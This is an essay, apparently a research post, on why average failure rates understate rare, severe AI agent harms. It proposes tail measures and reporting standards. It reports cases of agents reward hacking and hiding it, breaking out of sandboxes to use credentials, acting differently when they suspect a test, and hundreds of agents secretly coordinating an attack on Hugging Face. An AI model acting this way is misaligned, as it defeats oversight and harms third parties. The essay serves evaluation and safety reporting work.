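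Gray Swan's red-teaming contests, in which people try to break models' safeguards, show how concentrated successes can be. Participants succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each.

#### Constant cheating in one scenario

Agents sometimes cheat in nearly every run of a particular task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode task set.

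In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model with Gray Swan's lowest score. The prompt described the test as a measure of Astra's ability to play chess, but a chess engine was available on the computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that limited it to the model's own knowledge and reasoning. After reading the definition, Astra did not use the engine in any of five runs and lost every game. If the definition made no difference, the chance of this split would be one in 53,000.

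Adding the original chess scenario to a set of 25 scenarios that average 0.8% would raise the average to 4.6%, while adding the clarified version would leave it at 0.8%. Hoang argues that the original prompt was ambiguous, because tools could reasonably count as part of the ability of a model trained to use them. An average therefore also depends on what the tester counts as cheating. One safeguard is to try the instructions on people first, as METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, did for the tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025).

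### System cards

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the agent from other systems. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

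About 20 independent scenarios per model would usually be enough to detect a fall from 39% to 3.1%. Anthropic would need about 121,000 scenarios per model to detect a difference between 3.1% and 3.3%, so the two newer models are effectively tied. Part of the improvement over Mythos 5 may be because Mythos 5.2 treated the scenarios as possible tests, since its outputs mentioned that possibility more often than those of other recent Claude models.

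A percentage of scenarios is also ambiguous if each scenario is run several times. If Anthropic ran each one five times and counted it when at least one run used something from outside the sandbox, 3.1% of scenarios could mean anywhere from 0.6% to 3.1% of runs. The percentage also counts an agent that reads a harmless settings file the same as one that uses an administrator's password.

The choice of unit matters even more for very low rates. In its account of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that one group of unwanted actions, including work with checks disabled, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one run. If runs averaged 500 completions and no run had more than one such action, a rate of 0.01% of completions would mean 5% of runs were affected.

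#### What the cards add to their averages

Anthropic reports some individual incidents and results by topic as well as averages. Its account of Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which the model exploited a weakness in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 breaks down some overall results by topic. In longer conversations, the model handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. An average over all topics could have hidden both changes.

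Anthropic already reports the extreme result for dangerous abilities. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of a biology exercise in which experts wrote reports with the model's help, and no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The best result matters because the exercise tests what the model could help someone achieve. The equivalent for misconduct is the worst run, which readers need to see for the same reason.

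METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* identifies 24 incidents that developers had already described in public documents, excluding tests designed to provoke misconduct. Anthropic's system cards described 21 of them, and an OpenAI blog post described the other three. But the documents often gave few details, which made the incidents hard to grade.

Of the 21 incidents, 13 involved Mythos Preview, seven involved Opus 4.7 and one involved Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have watched Mythos Preview more closely or described more of what Anthropic saw, so these counts don't show that that model misbehaved 13 times as often as Opus 4.6. The 21 to 3 split between the companies may likewise reflect only how much each chose to publish.

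Anthropic's account of the July 2026 incident in UK AISI's testing is easier to interpret because it covers the worst run and the eight others with unsanctioned actions, and gives the total of 43 runs. Readers can see how often the agent exceeded its limits and how far it went.

### OpenAI's published cases

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Some of these cases involve failures that an average over separate runs would miss.

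In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, found a way to communicate on a message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Testers who ran each agent in true isolation would never see this failure, no matter how many runs they did.

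The 700 agents also do not count as 700 independent failures, because they all used the same board. They made up 58% of the agents on the board, which is different from the share of all ExploitGym runs that joined an attack.

Readers can't calculate a rate from the 19 cases either without knowing how many runs OpenAI searched to find them. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if OpenAI searched a million runs, and about one in 530 million if it searched 10 billion.

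The published cases were not a complete list. OpenAI discussed one incident only after an outside report exposed it. In that incident, its agents took over a German wiki and ran their own message board. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered this case similar to ones it had already shared. It also said that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and it promised a framework.

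Fortune (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. These reports help regulators learn about individual incidents, but to calculate an incident rate, regulators also need the total number of runs.

### Ways to measure the tail

Suppose a tester runs two agents ten times in each of ten scenarios and records how much damage each run causes. Each agent fails in ten of its 100 runs and causes $10,000 of damage in total.

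| Scenario | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | One failure, $1,000 | Eight failures: six of $100 and two of $800 |
| Backups | One failure, $1,000 | Two failures: $800 and $7,000 |
| Each of the other eight | One failure, $1,000 | No failures |

The average damage is $100 per run for both agents, but other measures separate them, and not always in the same direction.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
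|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 10% | 10% |
| Average damage | $100 | $100 |
| pass^5 | 50% | 82% |
| Highest failure rate in any scenario | 10% | 80% |
| Highest average damage in any scenario | $100 | $780 |
| 95th percentile of damage | $1,000 | $100 |
| 99th percentile of damage | $1,000 | $800 |
| Runs with at least $5,000 of damage | 0% | 1% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | $1,000 | $1,900 |
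| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $1,000 | $7,000 |

Agent B is more likely to complete five runs of a randomly chosen scenario without failing (pass^5), because it never fails in eight of the scenarios. Pass^5 is useful to someone who will repeat one ordinary job many times, but it doesn't measure how large the losses are.

The worst scenario depends on what the tester measures. Agent B fails most often on payments, but does more damage on backups.

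A percentile, or quantile, is the damage at a given position when runs are ranked from least to most harmful. With 100 runs, the 95th percentile is the damage in the 95th run. Agent B looks safer than Agent A at both the 95th and 99th percentiles because a percentile doesn't depend on how bad the runs above it are. Both figures would be the same if the $7,000 loss had been $7 million.

Reporting failure rates by severity does capture the large loss, but testers have to choose the severity levels before they see the results. Otherwise, they could set the threshold for a severe failure at $8,000 and report that neither agent had one.

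Expected shortfall is the average damage in the worst few per cent of runs. For Agent B, the worst five runs cost $7,000, $800, $800, $800 and $100, an average of $1,900. Expected shortfall is also directly related to the overall average:

average damage = 0.05 × (average in the worst 5%) + 0.95 × (average in the rest)

The worst 5% of runs contribute 0.05 × $1,900, or $95, of Agent B's $100 average. Agent A has the same average, but its worst 5% of runs contribute $50.

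### Why a sample average usually understates heavy-tailed harm

Suppose an agent causes $1 million of damage in one run in 1,000 and none in the others. The true average is $1,000 per run. There is an 88% chance that a test of 125 runs will include no damage, so that its average is zero. In the other 12% of tests, the average is at least $8,000. Over many tests the averages come to $1,000, but a reader who sees only one test will most likely see an average that is too low.

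The same thing happens when damage can be of any size. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, the chance that damage exceeds x is proportional to x^(−a) when x is large. A lower exponent a means a heavier tail, and the true average is finite only if a is greater than 1. When a is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite. As the number of runs n in each test grows, the share of tests whose average falls below the true one then approaches 1/a, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

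| Exponent a | Tests with an average below the true one | Increase in runs needed to halve the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 2,048 times |
| 1.2 | 83% | 64 times |
| 1.5 | 67% | 8 times |
| Thin tail, for comparison | About 50% | 4 times |

When losses have a heavy tail, more runs make the typical underestimate smaller but do not make underestimates less common. Real losses have some upper limit, so this pattern would end with enough runs, though the number needed could be impractical.

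There is little good data on the damage that agents cause. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model rated 41% of them as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as severe. If a minor incident cost $100, a significant one $1,000 and a severe one $100,000, the severe incidents would account for 94% of the damage. These dollar values are invented, people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, and the collection doesn't count runs without incidents. Still, the calculation shows how easily a small share of severe incidents can account for most of the damage.

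### The case for averages

The expected damage over many uses is the number of uses multiplied by the true average damage per use. In the worked example, if the test results matched the true rates, either agent would cause about $1 million of damage over 10,000 uses. A company that could absorb any single loss would have no financial reason to prefer one agent over the other. Expected shortfall and percentiles do not give this total, so they cannot replace the average in a decision about overall costs.

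In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims, as one of its main points, that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The company makes a separate claim about severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Expected harm is a sensible average to use because it includes rare catastrophes, provided the estimate gives them the right probability and severity.

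*Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model's rate of destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. It also describes Anthropic's warning that misconduct by a more capable model can do more harm. The rate fell by a factor of about 31, so expected harm from these actions would have risen only if the average incident had become more than about 31 times as damaging. The rates alone do not show whether it did, because they do not measure the damage per incident.

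Tail measures are also noisy in small samples. In the worked example, the expected shortfall for the worst 1% is the loss from a single run. If the true chance of Agent B's $7,000 loss is 1% per run, a repeat of the test has a 37% chance of missing it. If a run with no loss replaced that run and nothing else changed, expected shortfall for the worst 1% would fall from $7,000 to $800. The average would also fall, from $100 to $30, but by a smaller factor.

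The failure rate measured in the worst scenario also tends to be too high, because testers select that scenario after seeing the results. If an agent has a true failure rate of 10% in each of ten scenarios and runs each one ten times, the worst will show a failure rate of 26% on average. Testers can correct this by running the worst scenario again and reporting the new runs separately.

Developers should publish averages with enough detail for readers to judge the rare, extreme runs. They already do part of this when they describe incidents, so accusing them of hiding dangerous cases goes too far. The more common fault is that readers can't tell how many runs a described incident was drawn from, or which scenarios an average covers.

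### What a report should state

At a minimum, a report should include:

- the number of scenarios, variants and runs, with any runs the tester excluded and why;
- the number of failures in each scenario, under code numbers if the contents are private;
- the confidence interval, and whether the calculation treats scenarios or single runs as the independent units;
- the number of runs at each severity level, using levels set before the test, and an upper limit on the rate of any severe harm that never occurred;
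- a description of the worst run, and fresh results for the worst scenario;
- for incidents found outside the test, how many runs or sessions the developer searched and how;
- the tools and safeguards in place, how the tester checked transcripts, and how often the agent said it suspected a test.

Evaluators can do much of this while keeping a benchmark secret. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that they publish data on a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest private. Evaluators who cannot share transcripts can still share their configurations and explain how they checked for cheating. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, set a useful example when it published cases of cheating from its own tests and warned that the benchmarks might differ in the models covered and the number of samples per task.

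A report on Agent B could give the main results in a few sentences. The agent ran ten times in each of ten scenarios and failed in 10 of the 100 runs. Eight failures were in payments and two in backups. Average damage was $100 per run, of which $70 came from a single $7,000 loss in backups, the largest in any run. However, 100 runs are too few to rule out larger losses in up to 3% of runs, or in more if those losses cluster in particular scenarios.
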